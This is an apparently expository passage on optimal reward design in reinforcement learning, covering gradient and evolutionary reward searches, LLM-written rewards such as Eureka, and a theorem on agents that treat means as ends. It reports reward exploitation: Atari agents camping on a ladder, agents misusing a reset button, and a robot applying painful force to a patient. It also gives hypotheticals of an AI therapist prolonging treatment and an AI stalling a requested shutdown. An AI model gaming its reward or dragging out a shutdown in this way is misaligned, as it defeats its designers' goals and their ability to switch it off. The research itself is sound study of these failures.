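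*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, applies this idea to agents that plan, using a method called Policy Gradient for Reward Design. A planner that always takes the action with the highest planned value usually does the same thing after a tiny change in reward, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The method therefore starts by making the agent's choices slightly random, so that the probability of each action rises smoothly with its planned value.

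The effect of a reward on a planned value is then easy to work out. If the agent's plan collects a reward once, two steps from now, and the discount factor is 0.95, raising that reward by 0.1 raises the planned value by 0.95² × 0.1, or about 0.09. In general, the slope of the planned value with respect to a reward is the discounted number of times the agent expects to collect that reward on its best plan, which the agent can calculate while it plans.

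At each time step, the agent plans, acts and receives the designer's reward. It then shifts its own reward function in the direction that would have made its recent actions more likely. The shift is proportional to the designer's reward and gives the most weight to the latest actions. The agent improves its reward function during its lifetime, without an outer loop of simulated lives.

### A bird that adjusts its own reward

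Sorg and colleagues tested the method on the bird in the three corridors. The bird started with the designer's reward and learned its model of the world as it went along. The researchers compared it with an otherwise identical bird whose reward stayed fixed.

When the worm was visible, the results matched the pattern of the earlier corridor experiments. Adjusting the reward helped only birds that couldn't plan far enough ahead to reach the worm, and those that planned the least far ahead needed a separate reward for each observation-action pair to do well. With these separate rewards, birds of every planning depth came close to the best possible score within 5,000 steps. Birds with moderate planning depth reached that level sooner with a reward based mainly on recency, which has far fewer numbers to learn.

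In another test, the bird's model was missing the walls between the corridors and was never corrected. With the full table of rewards, the bird still eventually reached the best possible score, but learning took more than ten times as long. Planning now slowed learning, and the bird that learned fastest didn't use the model at all. It preferred whichever action had the highest immediate reward, so its reward function was really a list of preferred actions. For such an agent, Policy Gradient for Reward Design is the same as an older policy-gradient method called OLPOMDP.

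The method also improved scores when the worm was hidden. It did the same in Acrobot, where the agent had a perfect model but too little computing power to plan all the way to the goal. There, the agent that planned and adjusted its reward beat the one that adjusted its reward without planning.

Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the reward converges, typically to a local optimum, where small changes no longer improve it but a very different reward might still be better. One condition is that the agent's long-run score does not depend on where it starts. This rules out treating the 12 boards of Hungry-Thirsty as one environment in which chance picks the starting board, because an agent that starts on one board can never reach the others. The guarantee therefore covers a single lasting environment, and the resulting reward may depend heavily on that environment's details.

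### When the agent learns its policy too

The bird recomputed its actions from the current reward at every step. A learning agent's policy depends on all the rewards it has received so far, which makes the second factor harder to calculate. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) simplifies the calculation by considering only the latest update. The agent updates its policy using the designer's reward plus a learned reward. The program then calculates how a small change to the learned reward would have altered that update, and whether this would have raised the designer's score.

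A minimal example has one state and two actions, left and right. The agent goes left with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), where u starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. The learned reward for going left, w, also starts at 0. Suppose the agent goes left and the designer's reward is 1.

1. The agent updates its policy with a learning rate of 0.1. The new value is u′ = u + 0.1 × (1 + w) × (1 − p) = 0.05, so the agent is now slightly more likely to go left.
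2. The learned reward w appears in that formula multiplied by 0.1 × (1 − p). Hence du′/dw = 0.05.
3. The program estimates how the designer's score depends on the new policy. It reuses the same experience and divides by the old probability of going left, because the old policy produced that experience. This gives dJ/du′ = 1 × p′(1 − p′)/p, or about 0.5, where p′ is the new probability.
4. Multiplying the two gives dJ/dw = 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.0025.

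From now on, going left earns the agent slightly more than the designer's reward alone. If the designer's reward had been −1, the learned reward would have become negative by about the same amount. In the experiments, u and w were the many thousands of weights in two neural networks, and the program added up the effects over sequences of steps.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method on 15 Atari video games. In all 15, agents with the learned reward beat agents that used only the game score, and in nine the gain was more than 10 per cent on a scale based on human scores. Some of the gain may come from extra tuning, because they tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agents kept their standard settings.

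The tests on five simulated robots were fairer in this respect because they used the same settings for every robot. The agents received the designer's reward only once every 20 steps, which made learning harder. The learned reward improved performance on four robots and reduced it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. On three of the robots, agents trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as agents trained on both rewards, so the learned reward must have captured much of the designer's goal.

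Each agent in these experiments faced a single task. The method also evaluates the learned reward by its effect on the next policy update, so a reward that helps only after thousands of updates may look useless.

### Tracing a whole lifetime

The chain rule can also be applied across an agent's entire lifetime, as in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010). The agents in that paper learn a table of values much as the Q-learning agents did. An early reward changes one entry in the table. That entry affects the agent's later choices, which affect other entries and eventually the score. After each lifetime, the program works backwards from the last step to the first and adds up these effects for every reward. It then adjusts the reward function and starts a new agent, possibly on a new board.

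Like the original experiments, this method searches over whole lifetimes and a distribution of environments, but it needs far fewer lifetimes. In Boxes, Dabney and Barto ran it for 30 lifetimes, or 300,000 steps, and then tested the resulting reward on 30 sampled boards.

| Reward in Boxes | Total points |
|---|---|
| Simple handmade reward | 11,847 |
| Best from exhaustive search | 13,374 |
| Found by following the gradient | 13,833 |

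The gradient method's advantage over exhaustive search was only about 3 per cent. Agents using the reward it found learned very quickly on some boards and badly on others. That reward is still a valid answer to the problem as posed, because the designer's score was the total over all boards, but a designer who wanted reliable agents would have to choose a different score.

In Hungry-Thirsty, the search took more than 100 lifetimes but only minutes of computing. The reward it found did almost as well as the best one from the exhaustive search.

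The method only works if the agent has some success to start from. If the agent never eats, its score and the slope are both zero, so the search has no direction to follow. Dabney and Barto worked around this by taking a random step after each lifetime without points, which lowered the rewards for whatever the agent had done most. The calculated slopes also tend to explode or shrink to nothing as the program traces effects back over many steps, a familiar problem with such long chains.

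Dabney and Barto also tested using the true value of each state as its reward, which might let a designer who knows those values skip the search. In a world with three rooms and one goal, the agent did no better with these rewards than with random negative ones, apparently because it found a loop of high-reward squares and stayed there. The agent did well when they rewarded changes in value instead, as in potential-based shaping. The gradient search matched this result without needing the true values beforehand.

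### Evolving rewards in a population

Capture the Flag is a much harder setting. Two teams of two play a video game on a randomly generated map, and each tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base. Tagging an opponent sends them back to their base and makes them drop the flag. The team that captures more flags in five minutes wins, and the designer cares only about winning.

An agent takes 4,500 actions in a match, so a single reward at the end is very little to learn from. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, therefore gave each agent its own rewards for 13 events. The game's standard scoring awards these points:

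| Event | By the agent | By its teammate | By the opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capturing a flag | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Picking up a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Returning a flag | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tagging a player who has a flag | 2 | not counted | 0 |
| Tagging a player without a flag | 1 | not counted | 0 |

In the last column, the tagged player is the agent itself. The experimenters discarded these points and gave each agent random starting rewards, positive for events that help its team and negative for events that hurt it. Thirty agents then trained by playing in teams with and against one another.

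From time to time, the program compared two agents by their estimated chance of winning. The loser copied the winner's policy, rewards and learning settings. Each copied reward then had a 5 per cent chance of changing by 20 per cent, up or down. A changed agent played 1,000 games before the program could change it again. Training lasted about 450,000 games.

The evolved rewards changed as the agents improved. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled. Agents also spent more time defending their base towards the end. Picking up a flag is a means to winning, and it seems to have been worth most while the agents were still beginners.

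In *Capture the Flag*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) measure the agents' strength with chess-style Elo ratings, which reflect the chance of winning. The full agents reached nearly 1,600, above strong human players. Agents that learned from the standard points by playing against themselves stayed below strong humans. Agents rewarded only for winning or losing stayed near 500, the level of random play.

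Evolved rewards don't account for all of this, because the full agents also had a better memory and a population of partners. The closest test of the rewards alone compared agents that used the standard points with agents that evolved their rewards. Both kinds trained in a population, without the improved memory. On a version of the game without opponents, which neither had trained on, teams scored 14 flags per match with the standard points and 23 with evolved rewards. The standard points came from the game's makers, so a careful designer might have narrowed that gap.

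This search covers a very wide distribution of environments, but it doesn't score whole lifetimes. An agent that copies a better one also inherits its skills, so a reward succeeds if it helps a partly trained agent over the next few thousand games. Jaderberg and colleagues list this greediness among the method's limitations. Changing a positive reward by 20 per cent at a time also can't make it negative, so such a search would never find a penalty like the one for eating worms in Fish-or-Bait unless it started with one.

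### Correcting a designer's hints

Designers often have some idea of which steps are useful, and a search for a reward function can start from these hints without assuming they are correct. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) combined the designer's true reward, the designer's hints and a free correction term into one reward. Their program learns how much weight to give the first two in each state. An inner process trains a policy on the combined reward, while an outer process adjusts the combination to raise the policy's score on the true reward.

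They avoid tracing every step of learning by considering only its end. Write Δ(u, w) for the update that the learning rule makes to the policy. When learning has finished, Δ = 0. If w then changes slightly, u has to change as well to keep Δ at zero:

∂Δ/∂w + (∂Δ/∂u)(du/dw) = 0, so du/dw = −(∂Δ/∂w) / (∂Δ/∂u)

This is the second factor of the chain rule, and it no longer depends on how the agent learned. The program also favours rewards that work with a low discount factor. A reward that leads even a short-sighted agent to a high score must give useful feedback quickly.

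In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 steps. Gupta and colleagues gave some agents hints that rewarded a known good policy's actions, and gave others hints that rewarded a bad policy's actions.

| How the agent used the hints | Good hints | Bad hints |
|---|---|---|
| Added them to the reward | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Learned how to combine them | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Treated them as a potential | 9.0 | 500.0 |

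Learning the combination slightly reduced the agent's performance when the hints were good and protected it when they were bad. The odd results in the last row come from misusing potential-based shaping, whose guarantee covers potentials that depend on states, while these hints depended on actions. An agent that always follows good hints therefore keeps receiving γ times the hint minus the hint itself, which is slightly negative and discourages good actions.

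Another test used a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a misleading bonus of 50 for entering the central square. Agents that added the bonus to the goal reward could end up circling the centre. The program learned to give the bonus a negative weight, which turned it into a penalty.

However, a method that looks only at the end of learning cannot directly account for how much of its life the agent will spend learning, and the best reward in Fish-or-Bait depended on this.

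### Rewards written by language models

Language models add a different kind of information to the search, because their training text includes a great deal about how people write rewards. In Eureka, an early example, Ma and colleagues took their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write candidate reward functions as computer code.

The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, but no existing reward. It writes 16 reward programs. The system trains an agent on each and scores the agents by the designer's measure. It then gives the model the best program and a summary of how the score and each part of the reward changed during training, and prompts it to write 16 improved versions. If one part of the reward barely changed, for example, the model can rescale or replace it. A run has five such rounds, and Ma and colleagues made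 five runs for every task, so one task could require training 400 agents.

They tested the system on 29 tasks with simulated robots, including 20 in which two robotic hands work together. On 24 of the 29 tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. This result is more impressive because the training settings had been tuned to suit the human rewards, but the researchers who wrote those rewards may have tried far fewer than 400 versions.

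The 2026 system *Habitats* also relies on language models, but it has no separate designer's score, so it doesn't search for the designer's optimal reward.

### Which searches address the original problem?

Many of the later methods optimise something narrower than the average score over whole lifetimes and many environments.

| Search | What counts towards the score | Environments |
|---|---|---|
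| Exhaustive search | A whole lifetime | Many |
| Genetic programming | A whole lifetime | Many |
| Gradient through a lifetime (Dabney and Barto) | A whole lifetime | Many |
| Policy Gradient for Reward Design | The long-run average in one continuing life | One |
| Gradient through one policy update (Zheng, Oh and Singh) | The policy after the next update | One |
| Population of players (Jaderberg and colleagues) | Winning during the next stretch of training | Many |
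| Correcting hints (Gupta and colleagues) | The policy at the end of learning | One |
| Eureka | The trained policy | One task at a time |

The later work on keys and boxes, *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, belongs with the first three.

The formal definition allows a distribution with only one environment, so the methods in the lower half of the table can still show that a different reward helps a limited agent. But searching in one environment does not favor rewarding steps that are useful elsewhere over rewarding details that happen to help there. Eureka's rewards for a robotic hand, for instance, are weak evidence about which intermediate steps to reward in general.

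A search on one task is also worthwhile only if the benefit on that task justifies all the computation. After training 400 agents to find a good reward, the designer already has a well-trained agent and may not need the reward again. A reward that works across many environments can keep helping new agents.

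## When does rewarding a means backfire?

A designer who has used hundreds of training runs to develop a reward would like to reuse it in another world or with another agent. Some rewards work almost as well after such a change, but others make the agent do worse than it would have with the designer's own reward. The outcome can depend on how much reward the agent gets for a means and how easily it can repeat that means.

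### One reward in two worlds

The Dark Room is another of the worlds that Sorg and colleagues built for their worm-eating bird. After each meal, a new worm appears in the other right-hand corner. One move in ten fails and takes the bird in a random direction. The bird's location sensor can't distinguish between two dark squares in the centre. The bird has no limit on its planning depth, but it plans with a model in which its next location depends only on its action and its current sensor reading. This is wrong in the dark, where its next location also depends on which of the two squares it is on. The model predicts that if the bird steps into the dark and out again, it will sometimes emerge on the far side. With the designer's reward, the bird therefore keeps stepping in and out on the same side.

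In the Windy world, a fan in the bottom-middle square always blows away from the worm. On that square, 95 per cent of the bird's moves fail and the wind carries it the wrong way. The bird's model treats its movements as independent of the worm's position, so it can't represent the wind. With the designer's reward, the bird keeps trying to push through the wind.

In both worlds, the bird would eat more if it took the long way round. Sorg and colleagues searched for rewards with three coefficients: one for eating, one for the recent errors of the bird's model, and one for actions the bird has rarely tried. The search found 0.267, −0.963 and 0.047 in the Dark Room, and 0.219, −0.975 and 0.048 in the Windy world. Both rewards punish the bird for going where its model is wrong, while the small bonus for rarely tried actions gets it to build a model. They then swapped the two rewards and also tried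 a rounded version in both worlds.

| Reward | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
|---|---|---|
| None (random behaviour) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best found in Dark Room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best found in Windy | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded (0.25, −1, 0.05) | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that goes round | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The reward found in the Windy world worked as well in the Dark Room as the Dark Room's own reward. An agent using the Dark Room reward in the Windy world earned about 95 per cent of the best agent's score. Neither reward refers to dark squares or fans. The bird works out its model's errors from its own predictions, which it can do anywhere.

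Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. The swap changed the world but kept the bird and its kind of flawed model. In both worlds, a detour was better than crossing the difficult squares. If the only food lay in a region the bird modelled badly, the same penalty could keep it from eating at all.

### Rewards tied to one learner

Changing the learner can matter more. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues tested this in Hungry-Thirsty, using 200-step training episodes. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent without hunger. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the rewards again.

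A reward that is good for one learner may not be good for another. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings of rewards for different learners using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.07 between agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between agents with learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05.

One reward in the set pays 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 in every other state. Over 1,000 further trials, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible 400,000, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 averaged about 13,000.

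Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each rank rested on only ten trials and many rewards may be nearly equally good. But noise doesn't explain all of it. Using 1,000 trials, Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for each setting with the three best rewards from another setting. The differences were statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons, and the reward chosen for the setting generally performed better.

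They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. One of the rewards gives 0.2 to an agent that is hungry but not thirsty, so it rewards a means. In 30 repeat trials with this reward, agents trained with DDQN averaged about 139,000 steps without hunger, while agents trained with A2C averaged about 15,000. For A2C and PPO, another of the four algorithms, the best of the 107 rewards was the designer's own measure.

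Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar weakness. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that such a reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new policy from scratch. Researchers who test only the original policy will miss this failure.

### Agents that stay at the water

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to design a reward for Hungry-Thirsty. Each had an hour, could try out agents, and knew that the reward had to work wherever the food and water were. The experimenters then computed the best policy for each reward and checked whether it scored as well on the designer's measure as the best policy for that measure. 83 per cent of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 per cent passed when they were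 in opposite corners.

One participant's reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 for being fed but thirsty, and 1 for being neither. On the 4-by-4 board this participant used, walls put the food between three and nine steps from the water. Under this reward, an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking gets close to 0.5 per step. Suppose it instead walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back. Thirst returns after about ten steps on average, which gives approximately these results:

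- With the food three steps away, the agent spends most of those ten steps eating and averages about 0.67 per step, so the trip is worthwhile.
- With the food nine steps away, thirst often returns before the agent arrives. It averages about 0.41 per step, so it does better to stay at the water and go hungry.

The payment for quenched thirst is the same in both cases. It becomes an overpayment because the meal is harder to reach.

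Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to how people think about reward. Most participants (83 per cent) ranked the states from best to worst and gave them numbers to match. Only 30 per cent mentioned that an agent adds up its rewards over time, so that a small reward it can collect at every step may outweigh a large one it rarely reaches. The study used a single small world, and some participants' only experience of the subject was a course. But participants had a simple goal, a correct measure of success and a chance to test their rewards, and about half still produced a reward that failed in some layouts.

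### A searched reward meets a shortcut

A search that scores agents by the designer's measure should avoid many of these mistakes. Metoyer tested how well it still avoids them with a new task, and then with a new action.

Each of Metoyer's candidate rewards consists of four artificial drives, one for each of four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, putting something down, and working a door or box. A drive has a need h, which starts each episode at 0.5. The event lowers the need, and in some candidates the need then grows back. The agent's total drive is

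V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²

and its extra reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. Every drive has its own weight w, its own amount of relief per event and its own refill rate, so the search had twelve numbers to set.

In the reward that the search selected, picking something up has a weight of 0.632. The first pickup lowers that need from 0.5 to 0, which gives a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or about 0.16. The need doesn't refill, so later pickups give no reward. Putting something down and working a door are also rewarded only once per episode, while the need for new views slowly returns. Because each of these rewards is a fall in V, and all the weights are positive, the agent can't collect more from them than its starting drive, about 0.64 per episode. Solving the task quickly gives a reward of nearly 1.

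Metoyer compared two ways of searching, each with 120 candidates. One used an algorithm called CMA-ES, which gradually concentrated on the regions that had scored well, and the other drew candidates at random. The search took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, including repeat tests of the finalists. Each run's score was its learning-curve area, the average success rate over all of training, so an agent that succeeded from the start would score 1.

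The table gives the mean area for each reward and, in brackets, the number of runs out of 20 that solved the task. A run counted as solving the task if the agent succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time at the end of training. Both search tasks involve a key and a locked door, with either a goal square or a box behind it.

| Reward | Search task: reach goal | Search task: fetch box | Held-out task |
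|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Task reward plus novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Selected from random draws | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Selected by CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Handmade | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On the held-out task, the reward selected by CMA-ES did far better than the task reward alone (0.457 against 0.004). Metoyer published the planned comparisons before running the search, so this result was not picked out afterwards. The searched reward still fell well short of the handmade one, which is tailored to this task.

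Metoyer suggests that the door drive is to blame, though no experiment has tested this. The search tasks have one door, while the held-out task has several. The drive rewards an agent only for the first door it tries, which may not be the locked door it needs to open.

The two searched rewards' performance on the search tasks also predicted little about their performance elsewhere. Neither was reliably better than the other on those tasks, but their areas on the held-out task were 0.457 and 0.298.

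Metoyer then trained new agents on the goal task with the CMA-ES reward, but gave them an action that resets all four needs to zero. The action has no penalty, and using it at the first step gives the full 0.64. The mean area fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, and the number of solved runs fell from 20 to 4. In separate runs, agents that had only the task reward reached 0.286, so adding the searched reward had apparently become worse than using the task reward alone.

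Towards the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9 per cent of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. Their behaviour overall stayed close to random. After a reset, the first pickup and the first door are no longer rewarded, so the agents lose the guidance that the reward was supposed to provide. That alone would only bring their performance down to that of agents trained on the task reward, and Metoyer's experiment does not show why they did worse.

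In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a handmade reward had already failed with the same kind of reset. Agents learned to solve the goal task reliably in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and in 71 of 80 without it. Agents usually failed with the reset even though solving the task could earn more reward. A failed episode could earn at most 0.75, while on each of 200 layouts Metoyer found a successful route that included one or two resets and earned at least 1.46.

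A designer who knew about the shortcut could easily fix the problem by penalizing each reset. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of 20 runs solved the task, but with a penalty of 0.1 all 20 did. Metoyer writes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains", and the search could not find this remedy because the reset did not exist while it was running.

### How small an overpayment is enough?

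Metoyer's agents failed even though their reward favoured success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses the opposite case, in which an agent finds the best policy for its reward and the result is terrible for the designer.

They are concerned with rewards that mix up how good a state is in itself with how good its prospects are. Let r be the designer's reward and V∗ the value function under the best policy. The agent's reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, after multiplying it by some positive number c and adding some constant k,

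c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V∗

for some β above 0 and up to 1. With β = 0.1, for example, the agent's reward is nine parts reward and one part value. Rescaling the reward or adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the definition ignores both. Marklund and colleagues score a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run, and they measure value by how much more than the best average the agent can expect to collect in total from a given state.

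Their example has three states, and in each the agent can choose to move or stay.

- The *common state* has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to move on succeeds with probability ε at each step.
- The *means* has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there as long as it likes or move on to the goal.
- The *goal* has a large reward, M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one at the means and one at the goal. It collects −1 + 20 = 19 in those 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst possible average is −1 per step, from staying at the means forever.

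Now suppose that the agent's reward is correct except at the means, where it pays x instead of −1. Staying there earns x per step, while going round the circuit earns (x + 20)/17. Staying is better when

x > (x + 20)/17, which means 16x > 20, or x > 1.25

A reward of 1.25 for the means is only a sixteenth of the reward for the goal. Below that level, over-rewarding the means does no harm to an agent that finds the best policy for the rewards it is given. Slightly above it, the agent stays at the means, and its true average reward drops from about 1.12 to −1, the lowest possible.

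With the same numbers, conflation makes the agent stay at the means once β exceeds about 0.13. If the value of the common state is set to 0, the means has a value of about 16.8 and the goal about 18.9. The two values are close because the goal is only one step from the means. Mixing them into the reward therefore quickly raises the reward at the means but hardly changes the reward at the goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove that the critical β can be arbitrarily small. For any degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is best under the agent's reward has a true average reward of −1. Their proof uses an M above 9/β² and an ε below β/3. For β = 0.01, the goal's reward must then be more than 90,000 times the penalty for the means, and the average wait must be more than 300 steps. These conditions are stricter than necessary, but they show that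 slight conflation is disastrous only when the goal is both very valuable and rarely available.

Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem. If the designer rewarded the agent for the change in value at each step, the agent would get no extra reward for staying at the means.

### Where means become traps

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from their example. An environment is fragile if

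1. some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and
2. other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

Hungry-Thirsty nearly meets both conditions when the food and water are in opposite corners. The agent can't eat often because the food is far from the water, and it can keep its thirst quenched indefinitely without scoring a point.

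Conflation can arise when a designer deliberately rewards progress, but Marklund and colleagues concentrate on rewards that programs learn from human choices. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour, neither of which reaches the goal, may well prefer the one that ends closer to it. Standard methods assume that people compare only the rewards within the clips, so they attribute the preference to the reward of the states shown. Marklund and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where each clip is a single step and the person judges where it leads, the method learns the value function itself, which is full conflation. In the three-state world with ε = 1/15, an agent trained on that reward stays at the means whenever the goal is worth more than about 1.08.

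Marklund and colleagues take their main empirical examples from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), who trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the game score. A neural network learned a reward from comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, collecting its learned reward indefinitely. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right beneath a window where a suspect was hiding, instead of jumping up to catch the suspect. Sometimes it did jump but missed. Marklund and colleagues treat this as a separate fault, in which the learned reward function probably also gave reward for nearly catching the suspect.

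These examples show the trap more clearly than they show how it got into the reward. In most of the Atari experiments, the judge was a program that compared clips by the actual game score, so human foresight can't be the whole explanation. Ibarz and colleagues found that the exploitation persisted only when they froze the learned reward. While the comparisons continued, the judge could mark down a clip of an agent waiting around on a ladder, and the reward would change.

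Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical cases. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist is rewarded for each short success, it may keep setting one-minute exercises, because a cured patient leaves and brings no more reward. In the other, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system is also rewarded for steps towards shutting down. It might keep taking such steps without ever finishing.

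The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the two conditions to matter more widely but leave a general theorem to future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. So the theorem shows that slightly over-rewarding a means can be ruinous, but it does not show how often this happens.

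### What can a reward search reject?

This is consistent with the earlier experiments in which rewarding a means helped. Singh and colleagues also tried rewards that overvalued opening boxes or quenching thirst, and rejected them because the resulting agents ate less. A designer who writes a single reward by hand, or learns one from people's choices, has no such check unless they test the resulting agents by the true measure.

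The three-state world shows how this filter works and where it fails. Suppose a designer searches for the best payment at the means, again with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, using agents that find the best policy for any reward. The search rejects every payment above 1.25, because each scores −1. It does not reject a payment of 1, which scores 1.12. Now suppose the world changes so that ε is 1/30, and the agent has to wait twice as long in the common state. The highest safe payment, εM/(1 + ε), falls from 1.25 to about 0.65. The payment of 1 is now too high, so the agent stays at the means and averages −1, when it could have averaged about 0.59.

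If half the worlds in the search had been of this slower kind, the payment of 1 would have averaged only 0.06. A payment of 0.5 would have averaged 0.86, so the search would have selected it instead. A wider distribution of worlds does protect against failure, but only for the changes it includes. Even then, the search could select a large payment that fails completely in a rare world if it helps limited agents enough in common ones.

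A search that tested only weak learners could accept a reward for the means that is far above the limit, because a weak learner might never discover that it can collect reward by staying at the means.

A search also can't reject behaviour that the designer's measure doesn't penalise. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a comparison of Eureka and similar systems on simulated robots, including one that has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a searched reward scored well on that task's benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. On two other tasks, walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies scored above 75 per cent, and human raters judged all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both co-authors of the study, but the force result doesn't depend on their judgement.

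Designers can reduce these risks by adding the shortcuts they foresee to the search, as Metoyer recommends, or by continuing to correct the reward while the agent learns. For changes nobody foresaw, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that the agent treat its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. When the agent meets something new, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, it considers several goals that would have made the same reward a sensible choice in the original environments, and plans cautiously in case the literal reward is wrong.

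## Did evolution solve the same problem in animals and people?

Natural selection can take the designer's place in the optimal reward problem, although it does not plan. The designer's reward is reproductive success, and the agent's reward is an animal's inborn likes and dislikes. Animals whose likes and dislikes lead them to leave more descendants pass on those preferences, so selection over generations acts as a search for rewards. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, just as a simulated agent's tables are lost at the end of its life.

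Animals pursue things that are only means to reproduction, such as food. This alone doesn't show that food is an end for them, because they might have learned to want it. It also doesn't show that animals' limitations are the reason selection favoured such wants.

### Inborn and learned rewards

Psychologists call an inborn reward *primary* and one acquired by association *secondary*. In reinforcement learning, the agent's reward function corresponds to primary reward and its value function to secondary reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the animal's own nervous system produces the reward signal. The number r in the equations corresponds to this signal rather than to an object in the world, such as food.

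Clark Hull's influential drive theory allowed only a few primary rewards, each reducing a basic need such as hunger, thirst, sex or the avoidance of pain. Everything else became rewarding only by association with them. On this theory, a monkey that enjoys puzzles must have learned that puzzles lead to food or some other relief.

Harlow reported in 1950 that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Singh and colleagues list similar findings. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. These results show that curiosity is strong, but they don't show that it is innate, because a learned reward could be strong too.

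The evidence about the origin of exploration is more telling. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with food or comfort. Exploration also keeps its appeal without being paired with food, as something valued for its own sake does in a devaluation test. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded that it "seemed less and less likely" that exploration derived from hunger, thirst and the like. Everyone agreed that exploring helps animals survive, but they disputed whether each animal has to discover this for itself.

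Real animals don't fit the reinforcement learning picture perfectly, though. Barto describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When the experimenter tested some of them without first depriving them of food, they immediately ran more slowly. A simple Q-learning agent would slow down only after eating while full and finding the food less rewarding. The rats' internal state changed their behaviour directly, so a model of an animal's wants has to include that state and probably needs more than a table of past rewards.

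### Why not want only descendants?

If success is measured by reproduction, the simplest inborn reward would be for having descendants and nothing else. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked in *Information, evolution and utility* when selection would favour rewards for other things.

In their model, an agent chooses once whether to accept an option, such as a risky meal, or reject it. It succeeds, meaning that it lives long enough to reproduce, with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent gets a noisy signal about each probability. The crucial premise is that it uses the same rule to turn both signals into estimates, which represents the fact that no animal is born knowing how to correctly interpret every kind of evidence.

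Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Accepting food is worth a further y, whatever happens afterwards, so y is the agent's direct liking for food. Δ is the true difference p − q, and δ is the agent's estimate of it. The agent accepts when δ + y > 0, but accepting serves reproduction only when Δ > 0. If the agent's estimates are always exact, y = 0 makes the two rules identical, and any other value causes mistakes. With y = 0.1, for instance, the agent would eat a meal that lowered its chance of success by five percentage points.

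For an agent with imperfect estimates, the best y satisfies

E[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0

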